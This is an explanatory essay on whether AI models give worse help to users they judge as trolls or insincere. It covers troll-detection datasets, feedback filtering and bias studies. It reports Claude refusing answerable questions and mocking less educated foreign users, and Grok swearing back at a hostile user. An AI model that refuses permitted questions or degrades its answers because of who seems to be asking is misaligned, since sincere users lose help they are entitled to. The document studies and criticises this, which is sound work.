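The Bar Standards Board (2023), which regulates barristers, says the cab rank rule exists so that everyone can have access to legal advice. The Bar of Northern Ireland's *Access to Justice* adds that judging is the role of judges and juries, not advocates. Doughty Street Chambers' *Is it time to re-assess the cab rank rule?* traces the idea to Thomas Erskine, who defended the radical writer Tom Paine and argued against letting any advocate choose whether to stand between the Crown and a subject.

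This rule governs whether a barrister takes a case, and Claude took all five, so it isn't strictly the rule that the men in the experiment needed. The unremorseful men missed out on careful work afterwards. Barristers owe that care under separate duties to act in each client's best interests and to provide a competent standard of work. A competent standard is less than the most a barrister could do, so an assistant with the same duties could keep its reply to a troll short, provided the reply was sound.

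The barristers' rule also relies on screening by a professional client, usually a solicitor, who finds out what the person wants before instructing the barrister. An assistant's users generally come to it directly, without that screening. The rule doesn't apply when members of the public approach a barrister directly, as myBarrister's *Non-discrimination rules* explains, although the barrister still can't turn them away because their opinions or beliefs are unacceptable.

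Poor work is harder to police than refusal. St Paul's Chambers' *What Is the ‘Cab Rank’ Rule for Barristers?* describes a 2006 case in which a barrister who refused a gay client on religious grounds received a reprimand and had to pay £1,000 towards costs. That client knew about the refusal, but a client who gets half-hearted work may never find out. An assistant's users may not find out either. A client whom one barrister dislikes may do better with another, but an assistant's users have less chance of a better result elsewhere because a widely used model has the same habits in every conversation.

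Critics also doubt that the rule is fair. Matheson (2023) reports O'Connor's argument that it works as "first come, first served", which favours people who have money and understand the legal system. Equal effort from an assistant could have the same weakness if it means equal work on every message. Users who can explain a problem well would still get better answers, and the assistant may need to do more work for a terse user to give an equally good answer.

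Several of Cargill's readers didn't want a cab-rank rule at all. Some wanted bad actors to have less influence, and one feared that equal help would mostly benefit unscrupulous people, because principled people might use AI less. One suggested that the rule suits some fields better than others. Another pointed out that barristers choose their profession while a model can't decline a conversation, which matters more if models have welfare.

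The worry about bad actors is serious when the request itself would do harm. In court, the other side has an advocate too, but nobody represents the pensioner a user plans to cheat. The worry has much less force in the case of the dentist's letter. Giving a violent man poor advice about a court date doesn't protect his wife, and it could get him arrested for something a better answer would have prevented.

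### Judging a request and judging a person

An assistant can refuse to help bad people do harm without giving them worse help in general. To do this, it has to judge the effects of its reply rather than whether the user deserves a good one. Who the user is can still matter, because the same reply may be safe to give one person and dangerous to give another. If the man with the GBH conviction asks how to find out where his wife now lives, his record is a strong reason to refuse, but it is irrelevant when he asks whether a court will excuse him for a dental appointment.

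Cargill also distinguishes letting a judgement about someone inform advice from letting it degrade the advice. A lawyer who notices that a client shows no remorse might improve his advice by warning the client more firmly, because the court probably won't like the client and another mistake could do him serious harm. The advice gets worse if the lawyer instead says the minimum and hands over the letter to get the client out of the office.

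One way to tell whether a difference in treatment is justified is to ask whether the assistant could explain it to the user as part of its answer. "Be especially careful about this date, because the court may think you aren't sorry" is useful advice, but "I left out the examples because I didn't like your attitude" is not. The same test works for suspected bad faith. An assistant can reasonably tell a user that its reply is short because they said they were only trying to annoy it, but it would struggle to justify skipping a search because the message began with "lol".

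### The wrong in a false dismissal

A sincere user who gets a worse answer loses the benefit of a better one. They may also suffer what the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, calls testimonial injustice, which occurs when a hearer's prejudice leads them to give a speaker less credibility than the evidence supports. Fricker argues that this wrongs the speaker as a knower, meaning someone who has knowledge and can pass it on. In one of her examples, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Tom Ripley murdered her fiancé, Dickie Greenleaf, but Dickie's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition.

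Trusting a speaker involves believing that they are competent and sincere, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*. A prejudiced hearer may doubt either. In *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Dickie's father doubts Marge's competence. An assistant that mistakes a genuine "fix it" for a joke doubts the user's sincerity, even though the user has told it exactly what they want.

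Fricker points out that credibility, unlike wealth or health care, isn't generally in short supply. Believing one person doesn't leave a hearer less able to believe the next, so the hearer only has to match credibility to the evidence. Computing can run short, so a developer may have to ration an assistant's searches and reasoning. That shortage is no reason to believe users less, and an assistant can give a brief answer while still taking the user at their word.

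Many mistaken dismissals are not testimonial injustices in Fricker's sense. She imagines an ethicist who looks up an academic online, finds him listed under medical sciences and assumes he is a medic. The ethicist then gives too little weight to his views on moral philosophy, though he is an ethicist too. Fricker considers this an innocent error, and thinks it wouldn't be testimonial injustice even if the search had been hopelessly careless. Similarly, an assistant might treat "why are you so useless" as baiting because the user's earlier messages about a mangled table are no longer in its context. That would be a mistake rather than a prejudice, but the user would still need help with the table.

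The mistake is an injustice when it comes from prejudice about a kind of person. Fricker notes that accent can affect how much a hearer believes a speaker, especially in a one-off exchange. Spelling, dialect and second-language grammar can have the same effect in writing, and many chats with an assistant are one-off exchanges. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that hearers need generalisations about types of people, and that some of these are reliable. In the central cases of testimonial injustice, the hearer keeps a disparaging generalisation despite evidence against it, because of ethically bad feelings about the group.

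This is awkward to apply to a language model, which may have no feelings about anyone, but easier to apply to the people who train it. Fricker uses an example from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, in which a boy named Solomon grows up in a small rural community believing that women are worse than men at abstract thinking. Nothing he sees there contradicts this, so he isn't being irrational. If he goes to university, studies beside very capable women and still believes it, he is prejudiced. A developer whose model has learned from forum posts to connect rough spelling with trolling is like Solomon before university. If researchers then show that the model gives worse answers to people who spell badly, a developer who does nothing is like Solomon if he keeps his belief at university.

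Testimonial injustice can have lasting effects on the speaker. People who are repeatedly disbelieved may lose confidence in their own thinking, and a user who keeps getting thin answers could conclude that their questions are stupid. The treatment can also provoke behaviour that seems to justify it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Marge comes to seem hysterical because others treat her that way, which makes their judgement look correct. Similarly, a sincere user may start swearing after an assistant brushes them off, and the swearing then looks like proof that they were trolling.

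Fricker's remedy is a habit of noticing when prejudice may have lowered the credibility we give a speaker, and correcting for it. An assistant with this habit would presume that a message is sincere if its spelling or tone were the only evidence of bad faith. To train the habit, a developer would need examples that distinguish trolls from sincere people who write like them.

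## Datasets of trolls and what detectors learn from them

Researchers have published many collections of messages from difficult users, but few draw that distinction. A troll detector is usually a classifier, a model that learns to sort messages the way people sorted its training examples. If those people marked rude wording, the classifier finds rude wording, even if its developers call it a troll detector. So it matters who wrote the messages in a collection, who labelled them, and what the labellers were asked.

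### Labels for offensive wording

*ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) contains 6,837 messages that people sent to three older chatbots: a social bot on Amazon's Alexa, a Facebook bot that promoted carbon offsets, and a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist. Eight gender studies students rated the messages from +1 (not abusive) to −3 (inciting hatred or violence), with at least three students rating each one. The scale measures how offensive a message is, regardless of what the sender wanted. The students disagreed about messages such as "wtf", which can express abuse or surprise. The messages average five to seven words, so the collection probably includes many terse users, but nobody recorded which of them wanted an answer.

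*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses 10,166 opening messages to a public demo of Vicuna, an early open chatbot. Four researchers labelled the messages after an automatic filter had set aside those least likely to be toxic. They found 7.10% of the messages toxic. They also gave 1.75% a second label, "jailbreaking", for deliberate attempts to trick the chatbot into writing something toxic. That label records only one kind of intent, and doesn't cover someone who asks a harmless question with no interest in the answer.

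Their tests also show how much a detector's performance depends on its training data. A model trained on a mixture of six older datasets, including ConvAbuse, caught 5.1% of the jailbreaking messages. The same model trained on ToxicChat caught 83.5%.

Two detectors of "hostile users" can flag largely different messages. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) compares two on 777,453 English conversations from 2023, collected from the Vicuna demo and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. One detector was a list of wording patterns for insults, threats, demands, jailbreaks and similar behaviour, and the other was OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flags harmful content. Only 10% of the messages that matched the list also triggered the classifier's harassment and hate categories. The list caught demands and jailbreaks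 that contained no toxic words, while the classifier mostly caught requests for toxic material, such as racist jokes, that weren't attacks on the assistant.

Zeng and colleagues then used a Claude model to classify samples of the flagged messages. It classified only 9 of 78 messages flagged for profanity as hostile to the assistant, and 13 of 79 flagged as demanding as actually demanding. The messages wrongly flagged as demanding included ordinary instructions to answer yes or no. One of the researchers relabelled part of the profanity sample without seeing the model's labels and agreed with 91% of them. An assistant that reduced its effort whenever it saw swearing or a blunt demand would therefore mostly have penalised people who meant it no harm.

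After correcting for such false alarms, the researchers estimated that 0.90% of user messages mistreated the assistant. The true share could be higher, because a person checked 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in 4 of them. The share could also be quite different in ordinary use, since many people visit Chatbot Arena to test models.

The timing of hostile messages gives a better clue to motive than their wording. Jailbreaks and other forms of pressure appeared in 1.14% of first messages but only 0.53% of second ones, which suggests that users arrived with them prepared. By contrast, in conversations with at least twelve user messages, swearing, insults and threats rose from 0.53% of second messages to 1.25% of twelfth ones. Zeng and colleagues attribute the rise to frustration, which fits a user who types "why are you so useless" after the assistant gets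 a table wrong for the third time. Their moderation labels couldn't reflect this because the classifier scored each message in isolation.

### Labels for insincerity

A few datasets are meant to record whether someone was sincere. McLaughlin, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, described a competition in which the question-and-answer site Quora offered $25,000 in prizes for AI that could tell whether a question was asked in good faith. Quora supplied 1.3 million questions from its users, each labelled sincere or insincere. It counted a non-neutral tone, false information and sexual content among the signs of insincerity.

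These signs don't separate insincere people from mistaken ones. A parent who asks "Why do vaccines cause autism?" after reading a rumour bases the question on false information, but may badly want an answer. According to the competition's description, reproduced in *kaggle quora insincere classification 0*, the labels contain errors and the mix of questions doesn't represent Quora as a whole. A later project, *First Set of Training Data*, sorted 900 of the questions by hand into finer classes, including "rhetorical", "hypothetical" and "Not an insincere question".

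Tone also affects the labels in a newer collection of replies on X. For *In Bad Faith*, Chen, Leitch and colleagues (2026) used replies to posts by news organisations and US government agencies. Two people labelled 397 of them as good or bad faith, and a third settled disagreements. The signs of bad faith included deliberate misrepresentation, but also sarcasm, aggression and a lack of depth. A blunt, sincere reply could easily show two of these. By this standard, 68.3% of the replies were in bad faith.

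The two people agreed on 87.7% of replies. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.64. ChatGPT matched the final labels slightly better, with a kappa of 0.75. This shows that a language model can reproduce readers' judgements of bad faith, but not that those judgements are right, because nobody asked the people who wrote the replies. Of the 126 replies that people considered good faith, ChatGPT classed 23 (18%) as bad faith.

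*RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) provides some better evidence of intent. It uses 609 conversations with Lee Luda, a South Korean social chatbot with the persona of a female student. Users had posted screenshots of them on a fan forum, and three Korean speakers labelled what each user was trying to do, such as extract private information, run a technical test or simply chat. The post titles gave some indication of what users had wanted, which a chat log normally lacks.

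Everyone in this dataset shared a conversation with an audience, so a crude detector of engagement farming might flag them all. Yet the annotators judged that 300 of the 609 weren't testing the chatbot. GPT-4, an older model, picked the right purpose from six options only 38% of the time. It tended to label conversations as tests when people considered them casual, so an assistant with the same bias would suspect sincere users too often.

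### Grok in public threads

On X, users can call the chatbot Grok into a public conversation, so anyone who baits it immediately has an audience. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) contains 182,707 threads involving Grok from March to early October 2025, with about 1.1 million posts. The paper describes "disruptive engagement" as sarcastic or antagonistic behaviour aimed at performance rather than getting information, which covers both baiting and much engagement farming.

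Another model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, labelled the trolling. Its instructions begin with a careful account of intent, much like Hardaker's, and exclude sincere heated arguments and sincere persistent questions. But the rule for the final label is much looser and requires a "yes" for any conversation that contains sarcasm or clear misinformation. Under that rule, someone who sincerely repeats a false rumour and asks Grok to check it counts as a troll.

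Gemini then sorted the trolling conversations into types, including baiting, sealioning, insults and frivolous jokes, and recorded whether Grok seemed to recognise the trolling. Migliarini and colleagues don't report how common trolling was, or any human check of the trolling labels. Three people reviewed 366 of Grok's replies, but only ones that software had flagged for toxic language. The account of how Grok usually handles trolls therefore rests on the researchers' reading of examples.

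They conclude from those examples that Grok rarely confronts a troll or refuses to answer. It usually gives a short, friendly reply and moves to a harmless subject. In their main example, one user says they'd like to see AI go on a three-day bender, and another asks Grok whether AI can drink. Grok says it can't, because it has no body, and offers to analyse cocktail recipes. The reply suited the second user, whether they were baiting Grok or just wanted a joke.

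Grok sometimes copied a hostile user's tone instead. One user asked why a dead animal's feet were moving in boiling water, then swore at Grok and added a slur. Grok answered with slang and swearing, but also explained what heat does to muscle proteins. A detector of offensive wording would correctly flag this user's message, and an assistant that relied on it to judge sincerity might skip the explanation. The software flagged 366 such replies, or 0.09% of Grok's responses, and some of those were to users who had asked Grok to play a foul-mouthed character.

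The collection can't show whether Grok ignores some people altogether, because the researchers found threads by searching for Grok's replies, and users who got none would usually be missing.

### Helpers and trolls

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States. Users could give each reply a thumbs up or down, and Meta planned to train later versions on their feedback. But some people would give false feedback on purpose, and a model trained on it could learn to be offensive, so Meta had a practical reason to look for trolls.

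A companion paper by Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, divides users into helpers, who label messages correctly, and trolls, who often don't. "Troll" has a narrower meaning here than in Hardaker's work. It means someone who corrupts training data, whether from malice or, in one case, laziness.

The researchers built a benchmark called SafetyMix to compare ways of finding these trolls. It uses 30,000 real messages that crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, had written for an earlier study. Half were ordinary, and half were meant to be hard for a classifier to judge, such as insults with no rude words. The researchers simulated the trolls by assigning about ten messages to each imaginary user and corrupting the labels in a different way for each type of troll. They therefore knew exactly which labels were wrong, which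 nobody knows about real feedback.

In each experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on 200 examples to recognise unsafe messages, then tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled examples. Its error rate was 4% when all the users were helpers. The table gives the error rates when half were trolls.

| Type of troll | Messages | Labels | No filter | Message filter | Combined filter | Perfect filter |
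|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 80% reversed | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | Hard | 80% reversed | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy | Ordinary | 80% random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | Ordinary and hard | Always "safe" | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | Ordinary and hard | Always "unsafe" | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight | Hard, all unsafe | Always "safe" | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

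The filters work by cross-validation. The researchers split the training messages into parts, train a classifier on all but one part, and compare its predictions for the remaining part with the users' labels. The message filter removes every message whose label differs from the prediction. The combined filter first removes users whose labels differ from the predictions too often, and then removes suspect messages from everyone else. The perfect filter is given the list of false labels, so its results show how much a better method could achieve.

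A user's record helps because the classifier could easily be wrong in one disagreement with a user, but it probably isn't wrong in eight out of ten. Removing whole users without checking individual messages worked less well. Against ordinary trolls, it left an error rate of 23%, partly because it also discarded the correct labels these trolls sometimes give.

Another method, Soft PURR, combines the two kinds of evidence in one score:

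score = α × trust in this label + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other labels

Trust in a label is the probability that the classifier gives it, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the message itself counts relative to the user's other labels. Suppose two users each submit a label with a trust of 0.6, and α is 0.5. If the first user's other labels average 0.9 and the second user's average 0.2, the two submitted labels score 0.75 and 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter keeps the first label and removes the second, although both had the same trust. Soft PURR reduced the error rate to 15% with ordinary trolls but barely helped with unsafe trolls.

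No method improved on unfiltered training when the trolls were gaslighters. Ju and colleagues think this is partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of the hard, unsafe messages these trolls sent, so the classifier had little chance of learning that the labels were false. This weakness is serious because a real troll could easily behave this way.

The filters also removed a lot of good data. With ordinary trolls, only 54% of what the combined filter removed was troll data. Losing correct labels does little harm in training. But if an assistant used the same filter to choose whom to help less, nearly half of those choices would be mistakes, at least with this mix of users.

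### From simulated trolls to real users

Ju and colleagues also tested the idea on 527 messages people had sent to BlenderBot 3. Three crowdworkers judged each message. Soft PURR, which took account of the user's other messages, found the bad ones more accurately than a filter that scored each message alone.

But the crowdworkers had answered the question "Is the last message a good response?", and they could mark a message down for being rude, nonsensical or off topic. A confused user, or someone who typed "fix it" and forgot the attachment, could fail this test as easily as a troll. The experiment supports judging users by several messages when the aim is to find poor messages, but it doesn't show that the method can identify intent.

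A year later, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed 227,637 BlenderBot 3 conversations and classed 26% of them as adversarial. A conversation counted as adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, so a single flag was enough in a conversation with fewer than 20 messages. The researchers call this split relatively arbitrary. Crowdworkers judged 45.5% of the human messages in the adversarial conversations to be good, and much of the feedback in them also appeared genuine.

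Filtering by user helped only a little with this real feedback. A reward model trained on users' thumbs up and down agreed with a careful set of crowdworker judgements 80.7% of the time. Removing feedback from users who looked unreliable raised this to 82.0%. Training on crowdworkers' labels instead gave 88.8%, with about a quarter as many labels, but those labels had an advantage because crowdworkers had also supplied the test answers.

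A detector can also affect the conversation itself. According to Shuster and colleagues, BlenderBot 3 changed the subject whenever its safety filters flagged a user's message, so a sincere user could go without an answer because one word triggered a filter.

Judging users over time has another weakness when they write tersely. Averaging a user's scores evens out errors that vary from message to message, but not errors that recur. If a detector wrongly flags short messages as trolling, a user who always writes briefly will look suspicious every time, and a longer record will make the mistaken judgment seem more certain.

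Other user-level datasets leave out many of the people an assistant finds hardest to judge. *ROBAD* (2025), a system that detects bad actors from a series of posts, used records of Wikipedia editors and Yelp reviewers. The Wikipedia editors labeled as vandals were those whom administrators had removed from the site, so the labels reflect conduct that someone investigated. But *ROBAD* excluded users with fewer than five posts, and also posts with fewer than five tokens, which would normally rule out a message like "Fix it".

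*Cross-National Information Attacks* (2026), a study of suspected foreign influence in South Korean online comments, compared 70 known troll accounts with ordinary users. The researchers started with 100 people who had commented on the same articles as the trolls, so the detector could not rely on the topic. Three researchers read 20 comments by each person and kept only the 81 people whom all three considered clearly innocent. This made the labels more reliable, but the detector never learned from the 19 less certain cases.

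### Several raters for each message

If only one user labels a message, a false label can look like an honest one. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, had several users label each message and applied latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts items into hidden groups by the pattern of answers they receive. This method can recover the right label even when most raters are trolls, as long as the trolls are consistent.

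Suppose five people label the same messages. One is a helper who is right 95% of the time, and four are trolls who reverse 95% of their labels. On an unsafe message, the helper will probably say "unsafe" and the trolls "safe". A majority vote would then wrongly label the message safe by four votes to one.

Latent class analysis estimates each person's labeling habits instead of assuming that the majority is right. It starts by roughly dividing the messages into two groups and estimating how often each person says "safe" in each group. It then uses these estimates to sort the messages again, and repeats both steps until the results settle. Over many messages, the trolls' habit of contradicting the helper becomes clear, which makes their false labels useful evidence.

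In this example, each of the five labels is 19 times as likely if the message is unsafe as if it is safe (95% versus 5%). If the raters err independently, the five labels together are 19⁵, or about 2.5 million, times as likely. Even if only one message in ten is unsafe, the odds that this one is unsafe are about 275,000 to 1.

The method still doesn't identify which group is unsafe. Four trolls and one helper produce the same pattern of agreement as four helpers and one troll, with the groups swapped. Ilagan resolves this by assuming the larger group is safe, since any decent chatbot should produce mostly safe messages. If that assumption is wrong, nearly all the labels will be reversed.

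In Ilagan's experiments, 50 simulated users labelled 200 messages, with five users per message. When 90% of the users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, the method was highly accurate and always beat a majority vote. When the trolls labelled mostly at random, it was very inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote. Random labels carry no information, and if 45 of the 50 users are trolls, about 58% of messages have no helper among their five raters. Ilagan lacked the computing power to compare the method directly with the Meta filters.

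The method also requires each rater to use both labels at least once. An analyst would have to leave out safe, unsafe and gaslight trolls, who always give the same answer, as well as any helper who saw only safe messages. Users also have to do more work, because each must label about 20 messages, some perhaps from other people's conversations.

Having several raters judge whether a message is bait doesn't rule out a shared mistake. In Ilagan's experiments, every helper usually knew the right answer and every diligent troll usually reversed it, but readers of a message like "lol prove it" don't know what its author wanted. If five honest readers all take a sincere student for a troll, latent class analysis can't distinguish their agreement from that of five people who know the truth.

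### Intent and contrast cases

None of these collections has a reliable record of what the users wanted. Readers, moderators or models supplied most of the labels, and the SafetyMix trolls were simulated. Hardaker found very few confessions by real trolls, so researchers can't simply collect enough of them. They could ask people soon after a conversation what they were trying to do, but a troll might lie. They could also assign participants an aim in advance, but people pretending to troll may not write like people who enjoy it.

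Labelling a whole person is also a problem because their behaviour can depend on the chatbot. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers had chatbots talk to people who had posted toxic comments. Hostility appeared in 29% of conversations in the first round and 11% in the second, when the chatbots took a different approach. The participants may have differed between rounds, but the drop suggests that some people a detector would class as hostile were reacting to how the chatbot treated them.

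The datasets also contain too few sincere messages that look insincere. If most of the trolls in a training set are rude or brief and most of the sincere users are polite and detailed, a classifier can score well by learning manners and length. Some toxicity classifiers have a similar problem with dialect. A test set made in the same way won't expose the problem. Researchers would need messages such as "lol prove it" from both students and baiters, together with the earlier conversation, any attachments and what each person wrote next. The detector would then have to use that context, because the wording wouldn't distinguish the two groups.

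## Sincere users who get worse answers

Even without a troll detector, an assistant may answer the same question better or worse depending on how the user writes or what information it has about them. Most researchers who study this mark the answers right or wrong and compare the scores, but a lower score can have several causes. The model may have put in less effort, misunderstood the question, imitated the user's style, or given a reasonable answer that the scoring didn't accept. The cause matters to developers because training a model to try harder won't fix answers that failed for another reason.

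### User biographies

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies before multiple-choice questions. One described Jimmy, who came from a small town in Texas, had little schooling and was good at fixing old cars. Another described Alexei, who came from a Russian village, also had little schooling and wrote broken English. Two more described scientists with doctorates, only one of whom was a native English speaker. As in Cargill's experiment with remorse, only the self-description changed.

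The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and the small Llama 3 8B, all now well out of date, on 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions. On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when they saw no user biography. On the science questions, the drop was clear only for Claude.

Jimmy and Alexei differ from the scientists in much more than education, so the researchers also tested pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language, changing only the education. The table gives the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

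| Model | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude did far worse for the less educated Iranian than for anyone else, while GPT-4 hardly changed. Llama's score fell by 12 to 23 points with every biography, and it did worse for the more educated American than for the less educated one. Including any biography seems to have lowered Llama's score, regardless of the education level described.

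Some of Claude's losses were refusals. Across all the experiments, it declined to choose an answer to 10.9% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it saw no biography and 3.0% for less educated Americans. It told one user that a question about ovulation had nothing to do with his interests, such as fishing and folk music. It also refused to tell a less educated Russian user which type of bomb releases more of its energy as heat, though it answered "nuclear" when it saw no biography. Claude withheld an answer it could give because of who seemed to be asking, which is the study's closest evidence of scaling back effort.

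Poole-Dayan and colleagues also examined the tone of refusals, and report condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated users and for the other models. The wording suggests that the 43.74% is a share of refusals. If so, condescending refusals made up between 1% and 5% of all Claude's replies to these users. But some of the published examples answer the question, including one that begins "A bar graph, Alexei" and continues in mock-Russian English, so the figure may cover more than refusals.

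The examples also suggest a cause the researchers don't discuss. Claude began one reply with a stage direction indicating broken English, and in another it claimed that its own schooling had been mostly practical. The prompt was just a biography followed by a question, so Claude may have taken the biography as a character to play. Someone playing an uneducated villager will get science questions wrong on purpose. A real Alexei would find the answers just as useless and more insulting, but a developer would fix the problem by making clear whom the biography describes.

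Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two other explanations, which they didn't test. Human raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so training on their ratings could teach a model to tell less educated people what they expect to hear. Training may also make a model less likely to give answers that a user might misunderstand. Claude's remark that some terminology was "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village" fits the second explanation.

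Few people introduce themselves to an assistant as Jimmy does, and the researchers acknowledge that their invented biographies may exaggerate the effect. But they note that ChatGPT can store facts about a user across conversations, so an assistant may have access to someone's education and nationality even if they don't mention them again.

### Fluency

A message can reveal that its author is still learning English, even without a biography. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, studied how this affects help with writing, one of the most common uses of chatbots. They took real requests in Chinese for help with tasks such as emails, summaries and stories, and had a language model translate each one into English at several skill levels. The levels came from a rubric for second-language writing, which scores content, organisation, vocabulary, language use (mostly grammar) and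 mechanics (mostly spelling and punctuation) from 1 to 4.

The resulting dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 English versions. The weakest version of one request begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". The strongest uses correct English to make the same request for a reply of about 120 words.

The researchers gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and had another model grade the replies from 1 to 5. A prompt that scored one point higher for content, vocabulary, language use or mechanics got a reply that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. (They left out organisation because it overlapped too much with the other scores.) Making a model ten times larger added about 0.21 points, so a single weakness has a small effect, but someone whose English is weak in several ways could lose as much as they would by switching to a much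 smaller model.

The models mostly didn't copy misspellings or grammatical errors into their replies, but prompts with thin content, poor organisation or a limited vocabulary got replies with the same weaknesses. This result comes from only three models, Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Matching a user's style can be pleasant in conversation, but it is a poor way to help someone who wants an email drafted because they can't write a good one themselves. The draft may have perfect spelling but the same limited vocabulary as their own writing.

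The lower grades don't show that the models made less effort. To produce the lowest level of content, the researchers told the translating model to write something vague, off-topic or too thin to evaluate, and a vague request is harder to answer well. The grader compared each reply with a clean translation of the original request, so a model could lose marks for missing a detail that was garbled in the version it received. This probably didn't happen often, since people who checked 100 translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 on average for preserving the meaning.

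The analysis also held reply length constant, which helps to isolate other differences. But if the models wrote less for weak writers, the grades would show only part of the harm. FABLE also provides little evidence about terse users. It excludes the shortest 5% of prompts and 70% of the remaining prompts under 30 tokens, because fluency is hard to judge in a very short text.

FABLE imitates learners of English, whereas *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) used prompts written by people. The 124 participants, some of them native speakers, wrote 12,519 prompts for tasks from ten existing datasets, and the researchers tested these on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Qwen1.5 7B. On questions with a definite answer, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers, and the gaps for the other models were one point or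 less. Most participants rated their own English as advanced, so the gaps might be larger for people with weaker English.

The gap reversed when the models had to infer the rating a food review was meant to express. GPT-4o got this right for 77% of native speakers' reviews and 84% of non-native speakers' reviews. The models often overestimated how much native speakers liked the food, which suggests they misunderstood the reviews.

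The largest gap by far appeared when the researchers used a label in the system prompt, telling each model to respond as if to a native or a non-native speaker. With the correct label, Claude Sonnet's accuracy for non-native speakers on questions with a definite answer fell from 87% to 63%. When the researchers swapped the labels, its accuracy was 63% for native speakers and 87% for non-native speakers. The writing hadn't changed, so the label must have caused the drop.

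Reusens and colleagues found that Sonnet had answered several questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian, apparently guessing at a language the user might prefer. Haiku also did slightly worse with the non-native label, but because it explained why one option was better than the other when it should have given only its choice. The automatic scoring marked a reply wrong if it mentioned both options, though someone learning English might have welcomed the explanation.

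### Dialect, typos and uncertain language

Software can mistake a dialect for a failed attempt at standard English, or for hostility. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that the people who labelled training data for toxicity classifiers were more likely to mark tweets in African American English as offensive. Classifiers trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to flag such tweets as to flag others. Labellers marked fewer of the tweets as offensive when the researchers drew their attention to the dialect.

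This kind of error can easily lead a chatbot to dismiss sincere questions. If a chatbot dodges flagged messages, as BlenderBot 3 did, a filter with this bias would block ordinary questions from some Black users more often than the same questions from white users, even though the chatbot might be able to understand them.

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) sent messages in ten varieties of English to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and native speakers of each variety rated the replies. Replies to eight of the varieties, including Nigerian and Jamaican English, were rated 15% worse for condescension and 9% worse for comprehension than replies to standard American and British English. When asked to imitate the user's variety, the models showed even less understanding of the message and were especially prone to stereotypes.

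In medicine, small changes in wording can affect whether someone sees a doctor. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, added typos, extra spaces, and uncertain or dramatic language to patients' messages without changing the clinical facts. They asked four models what each patient should do. The altered messages made the models roughly 7 to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage the problem at home.

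A doctor might reasonably learn something from uncertain language, since a patient who writes "I think it maybe hurts" could be describing a milder pain. Changing the advice because of a double space is much harder to justify. The models may have learned from their training data that untidy messages tend to be about minor complaints. A model could make that false inference about the illness while reasoning as long as usual, and a patient who should have gone to a clinic would stay at home.

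### Rudeness

The evidence on rudeness is contradictory. In *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, and native speakers checked the politeness ranking. On English multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5 scored 60.0% with the politest prompt and 51.9% with the rudest. Llama 2 70B fell from 55.1% to 28.4%, barely better than guessing among four options. GPT-4 scored about the same with both, 75.8% with the politest and 76.5% with the rudest.

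Nearly all of the drop in scores came with the rudest prompt, which called the model a scumbag. With the second-rudest prompt, GPT-3.5 still scored 57.1% and Llama 51.3%. Yin and colleagues note that models may refuse to respond to highly disrespectful prompts, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so refusals may explain some of Llama's sharp drop.

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, got the opposite result from GPT-4o. They began each of 50 questions with openings in five tones, and the model answered 80.8% correctly with very polite openings and 84.8% with very rude ones. Their insults were milder, such as "I know you are not smart, but try this." The difference amounts to only two questions. It was statistically significant, but the test compared ten runs of the same 50 questions, so it shows that the result was repeatable on those questions, not that it would hold for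 others.

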